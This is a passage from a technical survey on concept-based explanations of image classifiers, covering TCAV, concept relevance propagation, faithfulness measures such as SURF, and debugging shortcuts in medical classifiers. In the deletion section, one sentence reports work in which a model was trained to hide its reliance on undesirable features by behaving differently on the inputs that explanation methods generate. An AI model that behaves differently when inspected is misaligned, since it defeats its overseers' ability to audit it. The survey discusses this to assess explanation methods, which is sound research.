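is the same number for every image. Either all the images count as positive or none do. In the invented classifier, streaks, blue veil and ruler would all score exactly 1, and so would a concept with a weight of 0.001. The result applies to many common image networks, including ResNet-50, where a single linear layer turns the final averaged activations into logits.

Aslam and colleagues propose using the last layer's scores in place of those from the few layers before it, which saves time because one dot product replaces a calculation for every image. They tested whether the scores agree, defining agreement for each concept as 1 minus the difference between the two layers' scores. One test used melanoma classifiers and eight concepts from dermatology, including regular and irregular streaks. Average agreement over the five preceding layers ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 in a ResNet-50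 and from 0.55 to 0.95 in a DenseNet-121.

These figures depend on how the CAV is made. Aslam and colleagues used the average activation of the concept images minus the average activation of the other images. With the more usual support vector machine, agreement in the ResNet-50 was only 0.68 to 0.76, and the scores varied more than twice as much between runs. A support vector machine relies on the few examples nearest the boundary, which change with each random set, so its results are less stable than averages. High agreement with the last layer is also partly a drawback, because it means that the earlier layers' scores are close to all or nothing too.

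The direction of a concept's effect can also differ between layers. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) examined 96 combinations of a class and a concept across eight layers of an image network, counting only significant scores. Most combinations were consistent, but 13 had a consistency score below 0.5, where higher scores mean more agreement. An analyst who tested only one layer might therefore report that a concept supports a class when a test on the next layer would have shown the opposite.

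*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the instability to concepts with almost no influence. The sensitivities for these concepts are close to zero, so a slightly different CAV can flip their signs. Adding examples stabilizes the CAV but not necessarily the score. The paper replaces the count with the average of Φ(αS(a)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score. With α = 1, the concepts in the invented classifier would score 0.98, 0.93 and 0.84, which restores their order by weight.

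They also derive a value of α that turns the score into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. This probability would help decide which results to trust, but it measures confidence in the direction of an effect, which can be high even when the effect is tiny.

### Scale and overlap

Sensitivities also depend on the scale of the neurons. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, give the example of a network that computes y = 0.1x₀ + x₁, where the two inputs are themselves the concepts. The second concept matters ten times as much as the first. But one hidden layer stores the first input as h₀ = 0.01x₀ and the second unchanged, so at that layer y = 10h₀ + h₁. Measured along vectors of length 1, the sensitivities are 10 and 1, which reverses the order. Their alternative is

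CG(a) = ∇c(a) · ∇f(a) / ‖∇c(a)‖²,

where c(a) is a function that predicts the concept's value from the activation. It gives the correct 0.1 and 1 at every layer, and it also works when no flat boundary separates the concept's examples from the rest. Bai and colleagues found that the scaling rarely makes much difference in trained networks, so the second advantage is probably the more useful.

Overlapping concepts are harder to deal with. Suppose that y = x₀ + x₁, one concept is x₀, and the other is x₀ + 0.1x₁. Measured separately, the concept gradients are 1 and about 1.09. Measured jointly, they are −9 and 10, because raising the first concept while holding the second fixed lowers x₁ by ten units for each unit increase in x₀. Both calculations are correct, but only the joint one holds the other concept fixed. Bai and colleagues found that separate measurements matched human labels better.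 If two signs of melanoma have overlapping directions, a report should state whether one was held fixed while the other was changed.

### Dividing up one prediction

Concept relevance propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues used to analyse the photograph of a northern flicker, measures contributions. It starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to neuron j, it adds zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to that neuron's input. The sum over all such neurons is zⱼ. Neuron j's relevance Rⱼ is then divided in the same proportions:

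relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. To isolate one concept, the method sets the relevance of all other concepts to zero at the chosen layer and then continues back to the pixels, producing a heatmap for that concept alone. By default, the method treats each channel as a concept. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same pattern detector to different parts of the image.

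A channel can be active without supporting the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that responded to buttons or keys. For a photograph of a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance, while the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost exactly reversed, although a list of active concepts would have looked much the same for both images.

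The formula produces very large relevance values when large contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons add 1.8 and −1.7 to the input of neuron j, zⱼ is 0.1, and the two neurons receive 18 and −17 times the relevance of neuron j. Relevance can also disagree with sensitivity, as it does in an endoscopy classifier discussed in the section on debugging.

CRAFT measures importance by variation. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and records how the class's logit y varies. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

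Sᵢ = E[Var(y | all the random numbers except mᵢ)] / Var(y).

The numerator is the average variance that remains when only mᵢ can vary. It includes variation from the concept's interactions with other concepts, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

The table shows these methods applied to the invented photograph. The relevance row splits the logit of 0.9 according to the rule above, which has no bias term.

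| Measure | Streaks | Blue veil | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Relevance | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Sobol index | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The Sobol index squares the contributions, which exaggerates the differences between them and removes their signs. A concept that counted strongly against melanoma would therefore look the same as one that counted strongly for it.

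In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) keep the sign of each concept's attribution and explain the difference between two classes' scores instead of one class's score. They use integrated gradients, which averages the derivative of this difference with respect to a concept's amount as all concept amounts rise from zero to their actual values, then multiplies the average by the concept's actual amount. In the last layer, this reduces to the concept's amount times the difference between its weights for the two classes.

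Their main example is a network that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. One concept mattered for recognising beagles in general but favoured the foxhound when the choice was between the two. Another was among the more important concepts for beagles but did little to distinguish them from foxhounds, probably because it was evidence for any hound. Dermatologists also often ask why a classifier chose one class over another, such as melanoma instead of a harmless growth.

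### Whether the listed concepts are enough

A list of ten important concepts can still leave out most of what a network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score:

η = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (the network's accuracy − chance).

To find the accuracy using only the concepts, a small network is trained to turn concept scores back into activations, and the rest of the original network is run on the result. If a melanoma classifier is right 90% of the time, chance is 50%, and the concepts alone give 82%, then η is (0.82 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 0.8.

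Completeness can show that concepts that look useless on their own matter together. In one example, the inputs are independent coin flips and the model outputs whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing all but one of the flips predicts the output no better than guessing, so completeness is 0. Adding the last flip raises it to 1, though no single flip should be credited with the whole increase.

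To share it out, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Their score, ConceptSHAP, gives concept i out of m concepts

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] · [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts. This is the amount that concept i adds to completeness, averaged over every order in which the concepts could join the list. Suppose that streaks alone have a completeness of 0.6, the ruler alone 0.5, and the two together 0.8. Streaks add 0.6 if they come first and 0.3 if they come second, so their ConceptSHAP is 0.45. The ruler's is 0.35, and the two values add up to 0.8. Yeh and colleagues show that this is the only rule that always shares out the full total, treats interchangeable concepts equally, gives nothing to a concept that never adds anything, and keeps the values consistent when completeness scores are added together.

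ConceptSHAP can credit a concept that plays no part in the classifier's predictions. Completeness compares predictions with the correct answers, and the small trained network can use any information that the concepts provide about those answers. For example, if a classifier represents rulers but does not use them, the small network may still learn to turn "ruler" into an activation that the classifier labels as melanoma.

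### Tests with a known answer

The most direct way to check an attribution is to test it where the answer is known. Kim and colleagues did this in an early experiment with captioned images, where each network's accuracy without captions showed whether it relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores followed this measure closely. For cabs, the networks used the picture more than the caption at every level of caption noise, and the picture's TCAV score was always high. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's score rose too.

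The comparison with heatmaps was uneven, though, because people had to judge importance from the heatmaps, while the researchers compared the TCAV scores with the answer themselves. A fairer test would have shown people the scores too.

Achtibat and colleagues tested their concept explanations with people. They trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the image, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction.

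| Explanation | Right when the border mattered | Right when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients, as a heatmap | 54% | 50% |

Participants were most confident with integrated gradients, which gave the worst results, and rated the concept explanations as the least clear. They also knew about the border in advance, so the study measured how well an explanation helps people confirm a suspicion, which is easier than helping them form one.

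Attributions can also be compared with the effects of changing the input. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a classifier of film reviews, two negative and two positive, with a combined completeness of 0.97. They then added phrases typical of each concept to the end of every test review. The classifier's average score, where higher means more positive, was 0.516 before the additions. Phrases for the first negative concept, such as complaints about wasted time, reduced it to 0.103, while phrases for the second reduced it only to 0.364. But ConceptSHAP gave the second concept a higher attribution, 0.306 compared with 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews that the first misses. The concept that is most useful for explaining a set of predictions therefore need not have the largest effect when the text is changed.

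Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark, *CEBaB*, to measure such effects systematically. They collected short restaurant reviews, and people rewrote them to change one aspect, such as the food or the service, while keeping the rest. The change in a classifier's output from the original to the rewritten review is the measured causal effect of that aspect:

effect = output for the rewritten review − output for the original.

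Each explanation method had to estimate this effect without seeing the rewritten review. Many established methods did not beat a simple baseline, which found another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compared the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. The classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, but the test would work just as well today. An equivalent test for skin images would need pairs of photographs that differ in only one sign, which are much harder to make than rewritten reviews.

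### Deleting concepts

Without such pairs, researchers usually test attributions by deletion. They remove concepts in order of attributed importance, starting with the highest, and record how quickly the network's score or accuracy falls. They treat a steeper fall as evidence of a better ranking.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons to distrust these tests.

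It is unclear how to delete a concept without affecting anything else. Researchers have painted the relevant pixels grey, filled them in with plausible surroundings, set the concept's amount to zero, and set parts of the network's weights to zero. A value of zero does not necessarily mean the concept is absent, and removing one concept may damage others. For example, Achtibat and colleagues studied a channel that responded to faint watermarks on photographs, which was a shortcut, but also to pumas' whiskers and spiders' webs, so setting the channel to zero deletes all three.

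Deletion can also create inputs or activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the network's behaviour on them may be unrelated to how it handles real images. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features by training it to behave differently on the unnatural inputs that explanation methods generate.

The second objection is strongest for pixels and early layers. In the last layer, each logit is a weighted sum, so setting a concept to zero subtracts exactly its contribution, even if the resulting activation is unrealistic. Kumar and Ahuja nevertheless measure faithfulness without deletion.

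### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Under one definition, an explanation is faithful if someone could calculate the network's outputs from it. The formula for that calculation is called a surrogate, and its error is the difference between its outputs and the network's.

An earlier measure comes from ICE, a method that factorises activations much as CRAFT does. Its surrogate rebuilds the activation from the concepts and runs the original last layer on it. ConceptSHAP's surrogate also includes a small trained network. Kumar and Ahuja object that no reader could do such calculations, so the difficult part of the explanation remains hidden. Neither surrogate uses the importance scores, which are often the main thing the reader sees. Both measures check only one class per image, so they miss errors on the other classes.

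Their own measure, surrogate faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum:

estimated logit for class i = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i) × (value of concept k).

It reports two errors. The first is the average difference between the estimated and real logits. The second is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities computed from those logits, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

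To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja applied them to three explanations of the same network, a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The first was perfect, because its directions and importances were the last layer's own weights. The second kept the directions but had random importances, and in the third both were random. Each cell in the table shows how often the surrogate and the network predicted the same class, followed by the error in the probabilities.

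| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's measure | 100%, 0.00 | 100%, 0.00 | 3%, 0.88 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 9%, 0.87 | 9%, 0.87 | 98%, 0.13 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.00 | 98%, 0.86 | 1%, 0.88 |

ICE's measure still shows perfect agreement when the importances are random. ConceptSHAP's measure is best for the meaningless explanation, presumably because a surrogate with a million trainable parameters can recover the class from almost any set of directions, but that doesn't explain its poor result for the perfect explanation. Even SURF's surrogate predicted the right class 98% of the time with random importances, so agreement on the top class is a poor measure of faithfulness, and the error in the probabilities is much more informative.

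SURF was bound to pass the first part of this check because its surrogate has the same form as the layer that defines the perfect explanation. The check can identify a bad measure, but passing it does not show that SURF is good in every other respect.

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods that discover concepts, allowing five concepts per output. They included ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP, an SAE, and CDISCO, which finds directions with an older matrix method. The other two, MCD and HU-MCD, represent each concept by several directions. The first two columns of results are for the 101 kinds of object, and the last is for a network that predicts attributes of faces.

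| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class | Accuracy on face attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% | 81.9% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | not tested |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 76.1% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 19.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 51.0% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 50.7% |

The completely random explanation had an error of 0.883 on the same object task. By this measure, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP are no better than random, and CDISCO is slightly worse. The SAE is clearly the best on objects, but MCD beats it on faces, so the ranking depends on the task. On a third task, estimating people's ages, the SAE's surrogate differed from the network by 3.7 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

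Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons. First, most of the methods look for concepts in images of one class at a time, so the concepts for "piano" describe images of pianos well and everything else badly. This counts against them in SURF, which tests every class on every image. Second, most methods don't try to reproduce the logits. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can fully account for the logits only by including a leftover component that has no meaning and cannot appear in the explanation.

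CRAFT's bad result probably also comes partly from a mismatch between its importance score and the way SURF uses it. A Sobol index is a share of variance between 0 and 1 and was never intended as a weight, so multiplying by it is unlikely to produce a logit of the right size. The surrogate still picks the network's class 90.6% of the time, compared with 1% for a random explanation. Kumar and Ahuja could reply that readers are also likely to mistake an importance score for a weight when they see it next to a concept.

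Adding concepts didn't solve the problem. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse, and the SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, but their gains soon levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts and less faithful with many, although an earlier deletion test had suggested that it was simply better.

### Beyond the last layer

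SURF works only for the final linear layer, where a weighted sum can describe the step from concepts to logits. It tests whether an explanation accounts for f, but does not test g. If the direction labelled "streaks" responds to rulers, an explanation that gives it the correct weight still scores perfectly. The perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's check consisted of the network's own weights, which nobody had named. SURF also cannot show how an earlier layer's colours and edges combine into a concept, or whether the network used a shortcut in the process.

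Concepts in earlier layers are harder to score because their effects no longer simply add up. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, work out what can still be guaranteed. They consider three ways to calculate a concept's contribution:

- Insertion starts with every concept at zero, adds one, and records the change in the output.
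- Occlusion starts with every concept present, sets one to zero, and records how much the output falls.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies the concept's value by the output's derivative.

If the output is a weighted sum of the concepts, all three methods agree, and the contributions plus the baseline equal the output exactly. For streaks in the invented photograph, each method gives 1.8. If the output is the product of two concepts with values 2 and 3, it equals 6. Insertion gives each concept 0, while the other two methods give each concept 6, for a total of 12. There is no obviously right way to divide the 6 between the concepts, because removing either one reduces the output to 0.

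When an explanation rebuilds activations from concepts, as those from CRAFT and SAEs do, there is another source of error. The contributions describe the output for the rebuilt activation, which may differ from the network's real output. Kůr and colleagues separate the two:

error of the contributions ≤ (real output versus rebuilt output) + (rebuilt output versus sum of contributions).

The first term is at most L times the reconstruction error, where L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can amplify a change in the activation. The second term is zero when the output is a weighted sum, and otherwise depends on how sharply the output curves. If the reconstruction is perfect, the concepts therefore contain everything needed to reproduce the output.

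Reconstruction is rarely perfect, and when it isn't, the guarantees are loose. On a ResNet-50 with between 5 and 50 concepts, the actual difference in the output was about a quarter of the guaranteed maximum just before the final layer, and about a tenth one stage earlier. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions that barely affect the output, while L is based on the direction that affects it most. When the decoder was nonlinear, the bound on the contributions' error was a hundred to a thousand times too large. A user would learn more by measuring the error directly. The framework is mainly useful for showing when contributions can be expected to add up and which part of an explanation is at fault when they don't. As Kůr and colleagues acknowledge, none of this shows that a concept matches its name.

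Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, take the more radical step of building a network whose concept contributions add up at any layer. They start with a B-cos network, whose units have no biases and compute

(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1),

where w is a weight vector of length 1 and B is a fixed number above 1. The cosine reduces the output when the input x points in a different direction from w. For any particular image, each layer amounts to multiplying its input by a table of numbers, and so does the whole chain of layers. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert an SAE without encoder biases into this chain and let the later layers see only the rebuilt activations. The predictions therefore really do pass through the concepts. Each logit is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is the exact sum of contributions from pixels.

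In one photograph, for example, a yellow-colour concept from an early layer contributed 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". In another, which showed basketball but was misclassified as volleyball, the same concepts, including a ball, jerseys and bare limbs, contributed to the logits for both sports, which helps to explain the confusion. Inserting the SAE reduced the original B-cos network's ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points.

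Exact sums are a stronger guarantee than most explanations offer, but they are not causal effects. The table of numbers depends on the image, so removing a concept changes how the network treats the others, as in the example of the product. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues checked the contributions with a deletion test, which has all the weaknesses that Kumar and Ahuja describe. Deleting concepts in the order of their contributions reduced the logit and the accuracy much faster than deleting them in the order given by Sobol indices or derivatives. At one early layer, accuracy collapsed after the removal of only a few concepts, which contribute to every decision the network makes. The contributions of such concepts can be exact and still give a dermatologist very little help in understanding why one mole looks more dangerous than another.

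## Debugging with concepts

Debugging a classifier takes four steps: noticing that something is wrong, identifying the cause, repairing it, and checking that the repair holds on new data. Suppose a clinic notices that the invented melanoma classifier raises too many false alarms. A developer identifies the ruler as the cause and removes the 0.8 it contributes to the logit. For the example photograph, this lowers the logit from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probability of melanoma from 0.71 to 0.52.

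This repair removes only the part of the ruler's effect that passes through the value labelled "ruler". In the earlier causal-effect example, the ruler also raised the value for streaks, so photographing the same mole without it lowered the logit to −0.3. The original classifier would favour a harmless mole in the photograph without the ruler, but the repaired version still favours melanoma when the ruler is in the picture. A developer would discover this only in the fourth step, by running the repaired classifier on photographs of the same moles with and without a ruler.

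| Step | What concept-based methods offer |
|---|---|
| Noticing a fault | Lists of discovered concepts or SAE features, if a person recognises a shortcut among them |
| Identifying the cause | TCAV for a concept somebody already suspects; relevance propagation for the concepts behind one prediction |
| Repairing it | Removing a direction or feature, penalising its use during training, or changing a CBM's weights |
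| Checking the repair | Little: this takes new inputs with and without the suspected cause |

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can test the first two steps by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know the right answer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a set of training photographs against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The resulting network told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds, and heatmaps highlighted them too.

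In the same study, 54 participants saw those heatmaps and rated whether dog-breed classifiers were fit to sell, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 respectively for a model with a planted shortcut, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some still recommended the faulty model. Across all the faults in the study, participants relied mainly on the model's predictions.

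That experiment tested no concept-based method. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added TCAV and asked the harder question of whether an explanation can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't suspect. In one task, a network estimated children's stage of development from X-rays of the hand. They pasted a hospital tag onto the X-rays of children before puberty, and in other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class it had been planted in. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and sound if it happened less than 10%.

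When the researchers tested each concept by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only the ordinary clinical concepts, the scores for the faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly, so an analyst who had not thought of hospital tags would have seen nothing unusual. Heatmaps often highlighted the tag even in a network that ignored it, but TCAV avoided this false positive.

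The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, on the same scale from 1 to 5. They warned half the groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
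| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. This result is less impressive because the warning also lowered their rating of the sound model. TCAV users rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one with or without a warning.

These results may not hold for every method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. The 2022 tests also left out discovery methods, which don't require the user to suspect anything beforehand. Those methods have found surprises such as the basketball jerseys, but no study covered here has given them the same blinded test.

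### Testing thousands of words

An analyst who can't guess the right concept can test thousands of them. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to multimodal models, which take images and text together and answer in text.

1. OpenCLIP, a public model of the same kind as CLIP, scores each image for each concept on a list of 20,000 common English words and some medical terms.
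2. For each concept, a linear regression predicts these scores from the multimodal model's activations. Its weights serve as the CAV.
3. The method computes how fast the log-probability of the answer "malignant" changes along the CAV, averaged over the images. Unlike a TCAV score, this average keeps the size of the effect.
4. It repeats the calculation on resampled sets of images and keeps the concepts whose average differs clearly from zero. With 20,000 concepts, the threshold for p is 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025.

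Janizek and colleagues applied the method to OpenFlamingo, an open model from 2023, using photographs of skin lesions. The concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). The images that activated these concepts most showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, not tattoos or bleeds. Like a ruler in the photograph, the ink is a sign that a doctor already found the lesion suspicious.

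The ranking also implied that ink would affect the model's answers for dark skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but for light skin only without them. The researchers drew ink dots on generated pictures of plain skin, and the model behaved as predicted. In another version of the model, concepts such as "neck" and "hair" lowered the predicted probability of malignancy. Tests on generated pictures of lesions on the face and scalp confirmed this, so the model might miss cancers there. For chest X-rays, the concept "wiring" responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which again indicate that somebody thought the patient was ill.

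An auditor usually has images from their own hospital rather than the model's training data, so a shortcut may be common in the audit images even if the model ignores it. Janizek and colleagues tested this with 60 models trained on simple shapes. One feature was negatively correlated with the label in the training images but positively correlated with it in the audit images. Their method found the true direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated concepts with the model's answers.

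The method failed on concepts about position, such as left or right, which heatmaps handle better. It also needs the model's derivatives, so an auditor can't use it on a commercial model that is available only through a programming interface. It stops at the second step, identifying causes without fixing them. As the tattoo example shows, a person still has to look at the images before trusting the name.

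### Instruments in endoscopy images

Two concept-based methods can give conflicting results about whether a model uses a shortcut. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-152 to classify images from inside the digestive tract as "normal" or "abnormal". The model classified 95% of the test images correctly. The paper examined two concepts, polyps and instruments. Polyps are growths that can turn into cancer, so they are a valid sign of abnormality. Instruments appear in images of both classes and should not affect the classification.

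The TCAV test used 20 pairs of example sets for each concept, with 45 images in each set. Instruments appeared equally often in the polyp examples and their comparison images, and polyps were balanced in the same way when testing instruments. Polyps scored 1 for "abnormal" and 0 for "normal" in every pair, while instruments had no significant effect.

Relevance propagation gave a different result. Storås and colleagues looked for channels with large weights in the CAVs and checked which of them highlighted instruments. In several normal images, the instrument channel had positive relevance for the class "normal". An instrument is not evidence of health, so the model seemed to be using a shortcut.

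To find out, they cut insertion tubes (the flexible part of the endoscope) out of some images and pasted them into images without instruments. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal images rose from 0.949 to 0.967. Both changes would be expected if the network treats a tube as evidence for "normal". It may have learned this from its training data, since Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) report in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that insertion tubes in this image collection appear mostly in pictures without disease. In a different network, they also found a group of "no disease" predictions based on tubes.

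The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tube, though. A pasted tube can cover a polyp, which would also make an abnormal image look normal, and its unnatural edges might matter as well. Pasting a piece of ordinary bowel lining of the same shape in the same place would control for both effects, but the main article reports no such control. The network probably does use instruments, but they may not account for the whole drop of 16 percentage points.

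Storås and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the methods represent a concept. Relevance propagation assumes that one channel stands for one concept, while TCAV uses a direction that combines all the channels, and a linear classifier can estimate that direction badly. The choice of layer may also contribute. They applied TCAV to the last block before the final linear layer, where its score can only be 0 or 1, which is consistent with the scores for polyps. An insignificant result for instruments therefore means that the effect changed sign from one pair of example sets to another, and does not measure its size.

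The sign may have changed because "instrument" was too broad a concept. Further analysis linked instruments marked with the number 20 to "abnormal", the opposite of the result for tubes. If different instruments push the prediction in different directions, the result depends on which ones are in the example set.

The researchers did not fix this shortcut. They had handled two others, black corners and bright reflections, by cropping the images and adjusting their contrast before training. The case also supports using explanations during development, where some gastroenterologists in the study thought they belonged.

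### Removing a concept direction

Once someone has a CAV for a shortcut, the simplest repair is to remove that direction from every activation while the network runs. For a CAV v and an activation a, the repaired activation is

a′ = a − [(v·a − t) / (v·v)] v.

Afterwards, v·a′ equals t for every image. Pahde and colleagues suggest setting t to the average of v·a over images without the shortcut. Gupta and Narayanan describe a version in which t puts the activation on the boundary between images with the concept and those without it.

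In the earlier CAV example, v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation a was (3, 1), so v·a = 2.6. Suppose v represents the ruler, and v·a averages 0.6 for photographs without rulers. The repair subtracts 2v to bring v·a down to that average, which changes the activation to (1.8, −0.6). If the first neuron detects streaks, its value has fallen from 3 to 1.8, although the streaks in the photograph haven't changed. Removing the ruler concept damages the streak concept because the two overlap. The second neuron now has a negative value, which a layer that replaces negative sums with zero could never produce.

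The direction that best detects a shortcut may be the wrong one for removing it. A CAV from a linear classifier detects which images contain the shortcut well, but it can give weight to neurons that help separate the images without representing the shortcut. For removal, Pahde and colleagues recommend a direction based on how activations vary with the concept label. With a yes-or-no label, this is the difference between the average activations for images with and without the concept, which Aslam and colleagues used for TCAV.

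### The Reveal2Revise cycle

The Reveal2Revise procedure repeats all four debugging steps until the model passes. Pahde and colleagues tested it on skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart recordings.

The first step, "reveal", looks for unusual behaviour. One approach computes which neurons were relevant to each prediction and groups images with similar patterns of relevance. In a melanoma classifier, this produced a cluster of photographs with rulers. Another approach groups neurons that play similar roles, and found neurons for rulers, hair and a bluish tint. A person then has to decide whether each group represents a shortcut or a rare but valid sign.

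Searching for outliers can miss a shortcut that the model uses all the time. When Pahde and colleagues planted a burst of noise in half of the heart recordings for one condition, the affected recordings looked like typical members of the class. Grouping predictions into a few typical strategies revealed the noise, because one strategy relied on it. The researchers found every shortcut they considered, but only by using several approaches. They also knew what they had planted, which made their task much easier than that of Adebayo and colleagues' participants, who had not been warned about shortcuts.

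In the second step, the analyst trains a CAV on a few affected images, ranks the other images by it, checks the highest-ranked ones and retrains the CAV with the corrected labels. This uncovered rulers and pacemakers that earlier labelling had missed. The CAV can also produce a heatmap showing where the shortcut is in each image.

The third step, "revise", offers several repairs besides removing the direction. The developer can continue training the network with a penalty on the derivatives of its output with respect to the pixels that show the shortcut. Or the penalty can apply to the derivative along the CAV:

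penalty = (∇f(a) · v)².

A small penalty means that the output barely changes when the activation moves along v.

For the last step, Pahde and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images and after adding the shortcut to images of every class. In one experiment, they added a black border, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma photographs used for training. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean images, then on images with the border. VGG16 is an older image network than the vision transformer.

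| Repair | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85%, 25% | 87%, 28% | 81%, 27% |
| Penalty on the marked pixels | 82%, 73% | 84%, 51% | 77%, 59% |
| Penalty along the CAV | 82%, 64% | 86%, 76% | 81%, 31% |
| Direction removed from every image | 42%, 58% | 82%, 59% | 81%, 30% |
| Direction removed from selected images | 84%, 59% | 87%, 60% | 81%, 30% |

In VGG16, removing the direction from every image halved accuracy on clean photographs, presumably because it also removed information about the lesions. Removing it only from images that met a condition, such as a CAV detecting the shortcut, avoided nearly all of this loss.

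In the vision transformer, the penalty along the CAV reduced the network's sensitivity to that direction from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the border rose only from 27% to 31%. The network was still using the border, probably through other directions. A developer who checked the repair only by measuring sensitivity to the CAV would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

Penalising marked pixels worked better for VGG16 and the vision transformer, and it needs no concepts if somebody has already marked the shortcut. But it can't correct a shortcut that has no specific location, such as brightness. When the researchers brightened the chest X-rays of some patients with enlarged hearts, the penalty along the CAV raised accuracy on brightened images from 53% to 82% in VGG16 and from 44% to 79% in ResNet-50, but only from 25% to 31% in the vision transformer.

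All these repair figures are for planted shortcuts. Pahde and colleagues also found real shortcuts, rulers and plasters, but did not measure repairs for those. They left out the older remedy of cleaning the training images and retraining from the start, which they consider too resource-intensive to repeat in every cycle. The comparison would still have been useful to a developer with the resources to do it once.

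### Removing features from sparse autoencoders

An SAE offers many directions that a developer can remove. If hⱼ is the value of feature j and dⱼ is its column in the decoder, the repaired activation is

a′ = a − (the sum of hⱼdⱼ over the unwanted features).

This leaves everything else in the activation unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in 2025, includes a measure of this kind of removal. The testers train a classifier on biographies in which profession and gender always go together, such as male professors and female nurses. They then remove the SAE features most closely tied to gender and see how well the classifier identifies professions in a balanced set. The score is

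(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best achievable accuracy − accuracy before),

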